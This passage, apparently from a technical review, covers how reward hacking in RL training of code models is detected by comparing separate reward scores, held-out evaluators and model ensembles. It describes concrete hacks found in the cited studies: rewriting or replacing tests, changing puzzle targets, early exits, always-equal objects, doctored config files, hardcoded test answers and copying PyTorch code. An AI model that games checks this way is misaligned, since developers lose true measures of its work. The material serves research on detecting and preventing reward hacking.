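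In ordinary programming tasks, a gap between visible and hidden test scores is less clear evidence of reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues expected hacks to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, but some legitimate programs also failed the hidden tests because they were slow or missed an edge case. In three cases, Claude Code used a heuristic that passed both sets of tests without solving the general problem. The researchers therefore reviewed by hand every problem that an automated method had flagged.

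The developer could run the example program on many new inputs. If it passes, the gap probably reflects a trade-off. If it fails, the correctness score was too high, but the failure could still be an ordinary bug. For a fair comparison, the developer would also run programs with equally high correctness scores but small gaps. If programs with large gaps fail much more often, the gap helps identify correctness scores that are too high. If the share of such failures also grows during training, the policy is probably exploiting the score.

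Judging readability requires human reviewers, who shouldn't know the scores. They should also review some programs with small gaps, since a sample of only programs with large gaps can't show how many hacks the comparison missed.

### A second opinion on the same criterion

A developer can compare the trained correctness model's scores with those of another correctness model or of a model that scores a different criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) showed on medical and science questions that these two comparisons detect different problems.

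They first had several judges apply the same criteria to the same answers, so that any disagreement came from the judges. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Results on an external medical benchmark were consistent with this. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge continued to improve.

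They then asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training, once with the list of criteria and once without it. Even after training with the strong judge, the results conflicted. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it had the list, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. Completeness had improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Most of this problem came from what the criteria left out, so a more accurate judge of the same criteria would not have fixed it. Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that all their judges share some errors, and they trained only one policy in each setting.

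For code, a developer could use both kinds of comparison. The table assumes that the trained correctness score has risen sharply.

| Second correctness score | Maintainability score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady or rises | The code has improved |
| Rises | Falls | A trade-off, or an error that both correctness models share |
| Steady or falls | Steady or rises | The policy is exploiting errors in the first correctness model |
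| Steady or falls | Falls | The policy is exploiting such errors, and the code is also harder to maintain |

The gap of 4.5 between correctness and maintainability fits both rows in which maintainability falls. A second correctness model would help determine which row applies, but if both correctness scores had risen, running the code would be better evidence.

### Components inside and outside the reward

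So far, the maintainability model has been a *held-out component*: the developer records its score but never adds it to the training reward. The policy therefore gets no reward for raising that score. If maintainability were part of the reward, the policy might learn to add tidy headings and longer variable names until the score returned to its reference average. The gap in the example would then shrink from 4.5 to 3, even if the code were no easier to maintain.

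Conflict between the components of a reward can reveal a problem. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues trained models on correctness plus a second reward, such as brevity or speed. The combined reward usually rose while correctness fell sharply. Some models learned to write programs that exited immediately, which earned the speed reward without solving the task.

Li and colleagues explain this with a theoretical model in which a policy chooses between two kinds of answer. A quick answer is always short and has a 10% chance of being correct. A careful answer has a 91% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being short. If correctness and brevity each earn one point, the quick answer earns 1.10 points on average and the careful one 1.01. They prove that an idealised form of GRPO will then converge on the quick answer, even if the policy starts out strongly preferring the careful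 one.

Both scores are accurate in this example, and a developer who looks at them separately can see correctness fall as brevity rises. One remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained on the sum of the rewards.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. As the researchers added rewards for format, syntax and similarity, the total reward increased, but the part based on running the code hardly improved.

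A drop in a component score is therefore informative whether or not that score is part of the reward. A high score is harder to interpret if training rewarded it, because the code may be good or the policy may have learned to exploit that score too. A high held-out score is better evidence that the code is good, although it can still rise because of an error it shares with the trained score.

Held-out components can also lose their independence if developers use them to make decisions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that measures used to decide when to stop training come under optimisation pressure. Jarmak makes a similar point about rerunning an agent until a monitor gives no warning, which amounts to best-of-n selection against the monitor. Picking the checkpoint with the best held-out score has the same effect, because even among equally good checkpoints one will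 look best by chance. A developer who selects checkpoints this way needs another component for the final check.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a developer treats every gap above some threshold as an alarm. The threshold catches 80% of hacks and also flags 10% of honest programs. If 5% of 1,000 programs are hacks, there are 50 hacks and 950 honest programs. The developer gets 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the alarms are real. In general,

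$$P(\text{hack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{share of hacks} \times \text{share caught}}{\text{share of hacks} \times \text{share caught} + \text{share honest} \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The result depends heavily on how common hacks are.

| Hacks among 1,000 programs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
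| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

A test set with many hacks can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it will be in practice. Jarmak gives the example of a grader tested on 40 defective outputs and 80 acceptable ones. It flags 32 of the defective outputs and 12 of the acceptable ones, so 73% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% of outputs were defective and the error rates stayed the same, 22% of its alarms would be correct.

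Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hacks. If 5% of programs were hacks, and a higher threshold caught 60% of them while flagging 2% of honest programs, 61% of alarms would be real. Jarmak recommends choosing a false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle, then measuring on separate data how many defects the threshold catches.

A second check also helps. If it had the same 80% and 10% rates as the original threshold and its errors were independent of the threshold's, it would confirm 32 of the 40 real alarms and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to flag the same honest programs.

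Even when most alarms are false, their total can show that something has changed. The original threshold would flag 10% of programs if none were hacks and 13.5% if 5% were. Across 1,000 independent programs, that difference is more than three times the expected sampling error. This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 10% as the policy changes. If the policy learned to write less readable code without hacking, the false-alarm rate could itself rise to 13.5%, producing the same total. Reviewing 30 randomly chosen alarms would probably distinguish these cases, since about nine would be hacks if the policy were hacking and none would be if only its style had changed.

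## What separate scores have shown during training

Several research groups have recorded two or more scores while training a policy to write code, which provides some evidence of how scores diverge when reward hacking begins. They computed these scores by running the programs or checking files, not by using learned reward models.

### Correctness and speed

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues gave a program a correctness reward if it passed every test and a speed reward if its slowest test stayed under a time limit. They used 3,741 training problems and 185 held-out ones. Each problem had an extra test with a large input, and they kept only problems on which a human-written solution needed at least 10 milliseconds of processor time for that test.

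The experiment used two time limits for the speed reward. Some correct programs finish within 60 milliseconds, so a policy can earn both rewards at that limit. No correct program in the held-out evaluation finished within 3 milliseconds, so at that limit the speed reward is a deliberate flaw that rewards wrong programs.

Each run lasted 500 GRPO steps, with eight programs per problem and no KL penalty. The table gives pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four programs passes every test). For generators trained with a 3-millisecond limit, it also gives the share of programs that finished within that limit.

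| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@4, 60 ms limit | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@4, 3 ms limit | Qwen3-1.7B: done within 3 ms | Qwen3-4B: pass@4, 60 ms limit | Qwen3-4B: pass@4, 3 ms limit | Qwen3-4B: done within 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.6% | 17.6% | 64.1% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 29.7% |
| Correctness only | 32.5% | 32.5% | 31.8% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 25.5% |
| Correctness plus speed | 9.6% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 35.0% | 10.8% | 91.4% |
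| Correctness plus speed, each standardised separately | 14.8% | 1.6% | 96.6% | 37.2% | 12.3% | 88.6% |
| Speed counts only if the program is correct | 35.5% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 59.5% | 58.5% | 27.7% |

With the 3-millisecond reward, the smaller model stopped solving problems altogether. In the example Li and colleagues give, its program outputs a constant without reading the input.

Before training, 64.1% of the model's programs already counted as fast. This is probably because the large-input test runs last, and only for programs that have passed every earlier test, so the timer measures most wrong programs only on small inputs. A very short running time is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking in a single program. The change during training is much stronger evidence, because training on correctness alone halved the share of fast programs, while adding the speed reward raised it to 98.4%.

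The results for the 60-millisecond limit are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues added the speed reward, the larger model's pass@4 fell from 59.3% to 35.0%, but the share of its programs that were both correct and faster than the human solution rose from 16.4% to 20.1%. A developer who had no use for slower programs might have accepted that result. The smaller model got worse on both measures, with the share of correct and faster programs falling from 10.3% to 4.3%.

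### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues' theoretical model of quick and careful answers explains why adding two accurate scores can lead to this. Its two parameters are η, the chance that an answer satisfies both criteria, and ρ, the chance that a careful answer is correct when it doesn't satisfy both. The model also includes a useless answer that satisfies neither.

| Answer | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short or fast |
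|---|---|---|
| Quick | η | 1 |
| Careful | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

Let $f(1,0)$ be the combined reward for an answer that is correct but slow, $f(0,1)$ the reward for one that is fast but wrong, and so on. The combined reward is *symmetric* if $f(1,0) = f(0,1)$, as when each criterion earns one point. The quick answer's average reward then exceeds the careful answer's by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

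In the earlier example, η was 0.1 and ρ was 0.9, so the difference is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, which is the gap between 1.10 and 1.01 points.

Theorem 1 covers symmetric rewards that never decrease when an answer satisfies an additional criterion and are higher for satisfying one criterion than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update eventually raises the probability of the quick answer to 1, whatever the policy's starting probabilities.

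Suppose the same random draw determines the rewards of both the quick and careful answers. With probability η, both answers satisfy both criteria and earn the same reward. Otherwise, the quick answer always earns the reward for one criterion, while the careful answer earns an equal reward only with probability ρ. The quick answer therefore never earns less and sometimes earns more. An answer's advantage rises with its own reward, so the quick answer has the higher average advantage regardless of the other answers in the group. As training makes quick answers more common, they also receive more of the updates.

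Quick answers may take a long time to become dominant. Li and colleagues calculated a case in which the policy begins with 50% useless answers, 45% careful ones and 5% quick ones. At first the share of careful answers grows, because they are much more common than quick answers and both replace useless ones. Quick answers then overtake them and make up 99% of answers after 10,235 updates. If correctness makes up 90% of the true objective and speed 10%, true quality first rises and then falls to 0.19, while a policy that always gave careful answers would score 0.83.

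Li and colleagues saw a similar delay in a maths experiment with a real model. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model on correctness plus a deliberately flawed reward for negative answers. For most of the run, its accuracy stayed within about 2% of that of a model trained on correctness alone, so a developer who compared the scores early on would have found nothing wrong. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the other model.

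The quick answer's win is reward hacking only when the developers value correctness enough that $\rho\, w_P > w_A$, where $w_P$ is the value they place on correctness and $w_A$ the value they place on speed. With $\rho$ at 0.9, they would have to value correctness more than 1.11 times as much as speed. On harder tasks, with $\rho$ at 0.3, that threshold rises to 3.3 times because careful answers fail so often.

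The theorem covers a single task with three possible answers, and it follows the average update instead of updates from randomly sampled groups. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, so the theorem explains the direction of the failure better than its timing.

### Why a smaller weight may only delay the collapse

Li and colleagues found that giving the second reward less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, again with a reward for negative answers, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. They gave this reward weights from 0.5 down to 0.1. Every run ended with nearly all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone.

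A weight that prevents collapse for one model and reward may fail for another. The larger Qwen3-4B avoided the collapse with a weight of 0.1, but when the second reward was for brevity, the same weight didn't protect it, and its pass@4 ended at 21.3% instead of 63.4%.

The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also enlarges tiny differences between learned scores. Suppose all eight programs for a hard problem are wrong, and two of them exit immediately. With a speed weight of 0.1, those two receive 0.1 and the others receive zero. The advantage is +1.73 for each of the two and −0.58 for each of the others. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages. The weight matters only in groups that contain a correct program, which are rare for hard problems.

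In the theoretical model, with ρ at 0.3 and a policy that at first gave mostly quick answers, even a relative weight of 0.001 was too large. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, favours the careful answer whenever the relative weight is below ρ. That gives developers a usable range, but they would still have to choose a weight low enough for their hardest tasks.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. In the maths experiments, a penalty weight of 0.01 failed to stop the collapse. A weight of 1 stopped it but also stopped nearly all learning, leaving the smaller model's accuracy at about 7%, close to where it had started.

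### Making speed depend on correctness

The remedy mentioned earlier, which rewards the second criterion only when the answer is correct, is what Li and colleagues call *trust-anchored gating*. With $P$ as 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, and $A$ as 1 for a fast program and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$P\cdot\frac{1+\lambda A}{1+\lambda}$$

Li and colleagues set λ to 1, so a wrong program earns 0 at any speed, a correct but slow program earns 0.5, and a correct and fast one earns 1. A wrong program always has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. They prove that in their theoretical model, the average GRPO update now favours the careful answer from any starting point, provided ρ is above zero and η is below 1.

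In the code experiments, gating kept pass@4 about as high as training on correctness alone did. The small differences between the two in the table could be due to chance, since there were only 185 held-out problems. At the 60-millisecond limit, the gated reward also cut the programs' average running time from 359 to 307 milliseconds for the smaller model and from 486 to 434 for the larger one. For the larger model, 21.5% of programs were correct and faster than the human solution, slightly more than with the simple sum.

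A correct but slow program must still receive some of the reward. Li and colleagues also tried a reward rule for maths that rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. Both models ended up writing nine-token guesses, probably because a guess is occasionally right, while a long correct solution received no reward.

Gating also needs a correctness score that the policy can't easily exploit. If a learned reward model provided that score, a false comment could make a wrong program count as correct, and the policy could then receive the speed reward as well.

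### Training on each score alone

To decide which score to use as the condition, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They measured how far each copy had moved from the original, using the KL divergence per token on 256 held-out prompts, and chose the reward that caused the least movement. They reasoned that an exploitable reward leads the policy to answers that the original model would hardly ever write.

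| Model and time limit | Drift when trained on speed | Drift when trained on correctness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 |

The method picked correctness in every setting, including maths, where the ratios ranged from 2.8 to 23.4.

The divergence has to be measured on text written by the trained policy. Suppose training leads a policy to write some unusual program 5% of the time, while the original model writes it once in a million attempts. The divergence measured on the trained policy's output is about 0.49, and it would rise to about 0.84 if the original model wrote the program only once in a billion attempts. Measured on the original model's output, it would be about 0.05 in both cases, because the original model almost never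 writes the program. For the larger model on maths, brevity ranked as safer than correctness by this second measure.

Dividing drift by the number of tokens can also change which score the method selects as trustworthy. On maths, the smaller model had a drift of 3.47 per token when trained on brevity, compared with 0.29 when trained on correctness. If the brevity-trained model's answers were nine tokens long and the correctness-trained model's were 300, the total drift per answer would be about 31 for brevity and 87 for correctness, and the method would have selected brevity. The same could happen with code, since a program that prints a constant is much shorter than a real solution.

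Li and colleagues concede that low drift doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the developers want, which is a particular concern for learned reward models. If a reward model overrates programs with reassuring comments, and the original policy already writes such comments often, training on that model's score could cause little drift even though the score is easy to exploit.

### Test results and the true answer

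Each arithmetic puzzle in *Countdown-Code* comes in two files, and the policy can edit both. One holds a set of numbers, a target and a blank for an expression, and the other holds the test. For the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The policy can instead change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or replace the test with one that always passes. The researchers trained the policy on the test result and a small reward for format, and kept the true score for comparison.

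Eight existing models were first trained directly on the same flawed reward. Two learned to cheat, and the other six became better at the puzzles.

They then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. All of these solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had done so by cheating. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters then reached cheating rates above 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. In the models that started cheating, the test score kept rising while the share of puzzles they solved stalled or fell, so some had abandoned an honest method they could already use.

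A second score has to cover the kind of cheating the model actually uses. One 7-billion-parameter model nearly always rewrote the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model always changed the target and never touched the test file. A check for changes to the test file would have caught almost every hack by the larger model and none by the smaller one.

The type of cheating also changed on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the models copied answers from the visible tests into their programs instead of editing files. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% after both stages of training. These figures are less certain than those for the puzzles because a language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

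Developers need a quality score as well as a cheating rate, as the attempts to stop the cheating show. When the researchers added instructions that prohibited changes to the tests, the cheating rate fell below 20%, but with the stricter instructions the share of puzzles solved dropped to zero. Reducing the reward for detected cheating worked better, because the models continued to improve at the real task. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best, with about 78% of puzzles solved and almost no cheating.

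### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* compares two ways of grading the same program. The *leaky evaluator* uses an ordinary Python testing tool, which runs the policy's code and loads any configuration files that come with it. A policy can exploit it with the three hacks described earlier: an early exit, an object that always compares as equal, or a doctored configuration file.

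The *strict evaluator* calls the requested function in a separate process and compares the returned value and the correct answer as text. An early exit produces no value to compare, the always-equal object can no longer override the comparison, and the configuration file never loads.

The researchers trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 difficult contest problems. The reward came from the leaky evaluator, plus a small component for format, while the strict evaluator only recorded results. When the prompt described the three hacks, the leaky pass rate rose for all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prohibiting the hacks in the prompt delayed and reduced them but didn't prevent them. In another setting, the researchers trained the models on synthetic documents about the testing environment before reinforcement learning and didn't mention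 hacking in the prompt. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict one for every model.

The researchers confirmed a hack only if the program passed the leaky evaluator, failed the strict one and contained one of the three known mechanisms. They required all three because a program can fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason or contain an exit command that never runs.

The strict evaluator also missed some reward hacking. The two Qwen models passed it on some problems, mostly by storing the test answers in their programs. Both evaluators use the same test inputs, so both accepted these programs, leaving no gap between their scores. The strict pass rate in these runs therefore partly measured another kind of hack, even though the policy never trained on that pass rate.

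### Behavioural scores in a search agent

The question-answering run mentioned earlier, in which reward and accuracy diverged, involved more scores but no code. Verma describes it in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a practitioner's book. The model had 4 billion parameters, and its reward combined correctness, a score for whether the retrieved text supported the answer, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed requests.

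At step 1000, accuracy had already fallen, but two other figures looked good: the support score was about 88%, and the model made about one search per question. By step 1302, where the text places the split, the training reward had also collapsed and the answers had become far too long. A developer who compared the scores at step 1000 could have seen the problem about 300 steps earlier.

It is less clear what the model had learned to exploit. Verma writes that the model searched a lot to earn behavioural points, but that doesn't fit with one search per question. The support score compared words in the answer with words in the retrieved text, so the model could also have raised the score by copying a wrong answer from a search result.

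Verma's solution resembles Li and colleagues'. It multiplies the behavioural part of the reward by a number that is zero for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a fully correct one, with partial credit in between. In a later run without this multiplier, performance declined but training didn't collapse, so simply adding the rewards doesn't always fail as badly as it did the first time. The evaluations are also noisy. Many early ones used about 36 questions per dataset, so the margin of error for a single dataset is roughly 16 percentage points.

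### From executed checks to learned scores

The code experiments used measures such as test results and processor time, which a reassuring comment can't change. Component reward models may lack this advantage, since the same comment can raise two learned scores. Test results and processor times can still mislead, as the leaky evaluator shows. An exact check of an arithmetic puzzle is accurate on hacked answers and independent of the trained score's errors by design, but a component reward model has to be tested for both properties.

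Evidence from learned scores is less direct. In experiments on medical and science questions, Yang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues compared language model judges that followed written criteria. Zhu and colleagues tracked a learned score during training on code, but compared it with test results rather than with a reward model for another criterion. Paul and colleagues trained reward models on separate criteria, but tested them on fixed collections of programs rather than on the output of a policy that was learning to exploit a score. None of these experiments measures how many hacks separately trained reward models would catch in a code policy's output.

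In a direct test, researchers would train a code generator on a learned correctness score and record separate readability and security scores at every checkpoint. They would then identify reward hacks by running the programs on many new inputs and reviewing some by hand, without looking at the scores. They would also need a comparison run in which the code improved without reward hacking, to find out how often the same score gaps appear there.

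## Hacks that every reward model scores highly

Comparing the scores of two reward models won't detect a hack if both models overrate the same code, if neither model scores the criterion that the hack violates, or if training has also rewarded the policy for raising the second model's score.

### Two models with the same errors

In the earlier example of quality plus error, choosing the best of 16 programs raised the score by 2.50, of which 1.25 was quality and 1.25 was error. Now add a second model that judges the same quality and makes errors of the same size. If the correlation between the two models' errors is ρ, the second model overrates the chosen programs by 1.25ρ on average. The average gap between the scores is then

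$$2.50 - (1.25 + 1.25\rho) = 1.25\,(1-\rho)$$

The score used for selection overstates quality by 1.25 in every case, but the visible gap is about 0.87 if ρ is 0.3 and about 0.13 if ρ is 0.9.

Averaging over many tasks makes a small gap easier to detect. At a correlation of 0.3, the average gap exceeds three times its sampling error after about 15 tasks, but at 0.9 this takes more than 100 tasks. At a correlation of 1, there is no gap, so adding tasks does not help.

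A hack may be closer to that last case than the measured correlation suggests, because the correlation describes errors across many ordinary programs, while a policy often exploits a single feature. Two reward models can disagree about most programs and still both overrate every program with a reassuring comment.

### What ensembles of reward models showed

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from *ensembles*, groups of reward models whose scores are combined into one reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of the same pretrained network on the same data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the last layer. They combined the five scores in three ways:

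- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement

Suppose one of five models wrongly scores an answer 5 and the other four score it 1. The mean is 1.8, the lowest score is 1, and the variance penalty with λ at 0.5 gives 0.52. If all five models make the same mistake and score the answer 5, all three methods give 5.

The policy answered general text instructions, and a larger reward model stood in for the true objective, as in the work of Gao and colleagues. When Coste and colleagues selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimisation using the lowest score or the variance penalty, even after deliberately reversing a quarter of the training labels. Using the mean led to overoptimisation with the reversed labels. In reinforcement learning with those labels, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods needed a small KL penalty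 of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which also lowered the quality of the answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each network five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size.

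One task was to summarise Reddit posts. The 25 models with 770 million parameters were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Each model then chose the best of 64 summaries, and the other models scored its choice.

| Model that scores the summary | Average score without selection | Average score for the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.79 | 2.91 |
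| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | 0.79 | 2.74 |
| Different pretraining seed | 0.79 | 2.35 |

The gap was 0.56 for models with different pretraining and 0.16 for models with the same pretraining. A developer who fine-tuned both reward models from the same network would therefore have seen less than a third of the larger gap. Even 0.56 may be too low, because all 25 models learned from the same preference data and could have picked up the same errors from it. The difference remained in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, the gap was 0.53 with different pretraining and 0.25 with the same pretraining.

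The same problem affects an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who used one reward model to train the policy and another, trained on separate preference data, to measure the results. A gap appeared between the two models' scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models were pretrained on the same data, so the gap may understate the hacking.

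Ensembles helped in reinforcement learning too, and again helped more when their members were pretrained separately. In one comparison, with 770-million-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, a larger reward model scored the resulting summaries. Their average score was 1.43 after training on a single model, 1.56 with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 2.04 with a separately pretrained ensemble. But with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score in all three cases, so even the separately pretrained ensemble did not prevent overoptimisation.

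### When every member agrees

Eisenstein and colleagues also found patterns that every member of an ensemble rewarded. When they trained a chat assistant, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with the whole ensemble, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training a summarization model for quality doubled the length of its summaries and made it copy more of the original post. Training for factual accuracy made the summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

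Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree mostly about close calls. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate the same pattern in the same direction. For example, if the better programs in a set of training pairs have slightly more comments, five code reward models trained on those pairs may all give high scores to a program that is mostly comments.

The reward models still disagree about other outputs. As training continued, the rank correlation between their scores fell, especially for models with different pretraining. A developer who compares two models' scores could therefore find many errors in a policy's output and still miss its most common hack.

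A separate evaluator can also miss reward hacking if it learned from the same preference data as the reward models it is meant to check. The larger reward model that scored the finished policies shared its preference data with the smaller reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, revealed more reward hacking in the chat and summary policies than the larger reward model had.

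Later designs reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs by sharing more of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles with several output heads on one network, ensembles that use small trainable additions to a network (LoRA), and a method that averages the weights of several reward models. It cites a comparison in which the LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than those with several output heads. Averaging the weights may produce a more reliable reward, but it leaves only one score, so a developer can't check whether the models disagree.

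### How much evidence agreement provides

Two papers from 2026 measured the overlap in errors among language models that act as judges. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent judges. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.4 limits even a very large panel to the equivalent of 2.5 independent judges.

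*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones on its main data, and as much as 2.89 to 3.36 on two other datasets. Even a unanimous verdict from all ten provided no more evidence than that many independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

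Using different models helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. These judges compared ordinary answers, so the overlap among code reward models may differ, and it may be much higher for any particular hack.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that an ensemble can't, by itself, rank errors that all its members score highly. If a false comment adds 2 points to every model's score, the differences between the models' scores stay the same. To find the error, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the result of running the code.

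Before training, a developer can estimate how much two reward models' errors overlap by testing both on pairs of programs where execution has shown which one is right. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of the pairs and the other on 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of the pairs. If both are wrong on 6%, the correlation between their errors is (0.06 − 0.02) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.33. Known hacks need a separate estimate, because ordinary pairs would contain too few of them to affect the result.

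### A correct program that skips the task

Two reward models can also miss a hack without making any error. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each task came with a working implementation in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and asked for a faster version in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The researchers ran each kernel on random inputs and compared its output with that of the PyTorch version. A wrong kernel earned nothing, and a correct one earned

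$$0.3 + \frac{\text{running time of the PyTorch version}}{\text{running time of the kernel}}$$

In early runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy often copied the PyTorch code instead of writing a kernel. The copy gave the right output at the original speed, so it earned a reward of 1.3. If the other 15 programs in its group failed, GRPO gave the copy an advantage of +3.87. Some programs contained a broken kernel and fell back on PyTorch when it failed, and others inherited the PyTorch version.

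A stronger model with 32 billion parameters used a less obvious hack on tasks that combined several operations. It wrote new code for the simple operations and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch.

Accurate component reward models for correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security could all give the copied code a good score. Its output is correct, and it runs at the same speed as PyTorch, which is better than many honest attempts. Even the finished model averaged only 0.40 times PyTorch's speed per attempt, with failures counted as zero. A call to a well-known library is also easier to read than a handwritten kernel and avoids the memory errors that such kernels can contain.

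Those scores would also be reasonable, since calling an established library is usually good practice. The copy is a hack only because the developers wanted a new kernel. The criteria don't include whether the program follows the instructions, which prohibited most of PyTorch's neural-network functions. The tests compared only outputs, so they couldn't detect the violation. A learned reward model might detect it, but only if it had been trained to penalise correct code that breaks an instruction.

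Baronio and colleagues instead searched the text of each program. They gave a reward of zero to any kernel that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions, or the Python keywords `try`, `except` or `pass`, which had appeared in the other hacks. The rules take little compute, and a reassuring comment in the code doesn't affect the result, but they can reject a legitimate kernel that uses one of those keywords. The researchers also had to see the hacks before they could write the rules.

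They also found a flaw in the benchmark. It ran the PyTorch version just before the kernel, and the kernel could receive the same block of memory with the right answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the output could then pass. A second correctness score might have exposed this, because the program was wrong and a reward model that recognised the missing calculation could have scored it lower. The researchers fixed the flaw by running the kernel first.

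### Searching for the criterion a program fails

No developer can list every criterion in advance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, therefore trained a second language model, the *critic*, to propose a criterion that a particular program is likely to fail. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if program $y$ satisfies criterion $c$ for task $x$, and 0 otherwise. A program satisfies every criterion only if

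$$\min_c R(x,y,c) = 1$$

One check is therefore enough to reject a bad program, provided the critic finds a criterion that it fails.

For code, each criterion is a test input, and training works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight programs for a problem.
2. The critic reads each program and proposes two inputs on which it might fail.
3. A *validator* runs each input on the program and on a reference solution, and compares the outputs.
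4. The policy learns to prefer programs that pass, and the critic learns to prefer valid inputs that expose a failure.

In one problem, a function had to resize a drawing and fill only the new area with empty pixels. The policy's program created an empty drawing of the right size and lost the old picture. Before training, the critic proposed resizing a drawing with no pixels, which the program handled correctly. After training, it proposed enlarging a completely filled drawing, which exposed the bug.

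Wu and colleagues compared this method with training on rewards from unit tests and from AceCodeRM, the early code reward model by Zeng and colleagues. The table gives the average percentage of problems that two 7-billion-parameter models solved across nine benchmark variants.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| AceCodeRM | 49.1 | 55.3 |
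| Unit tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

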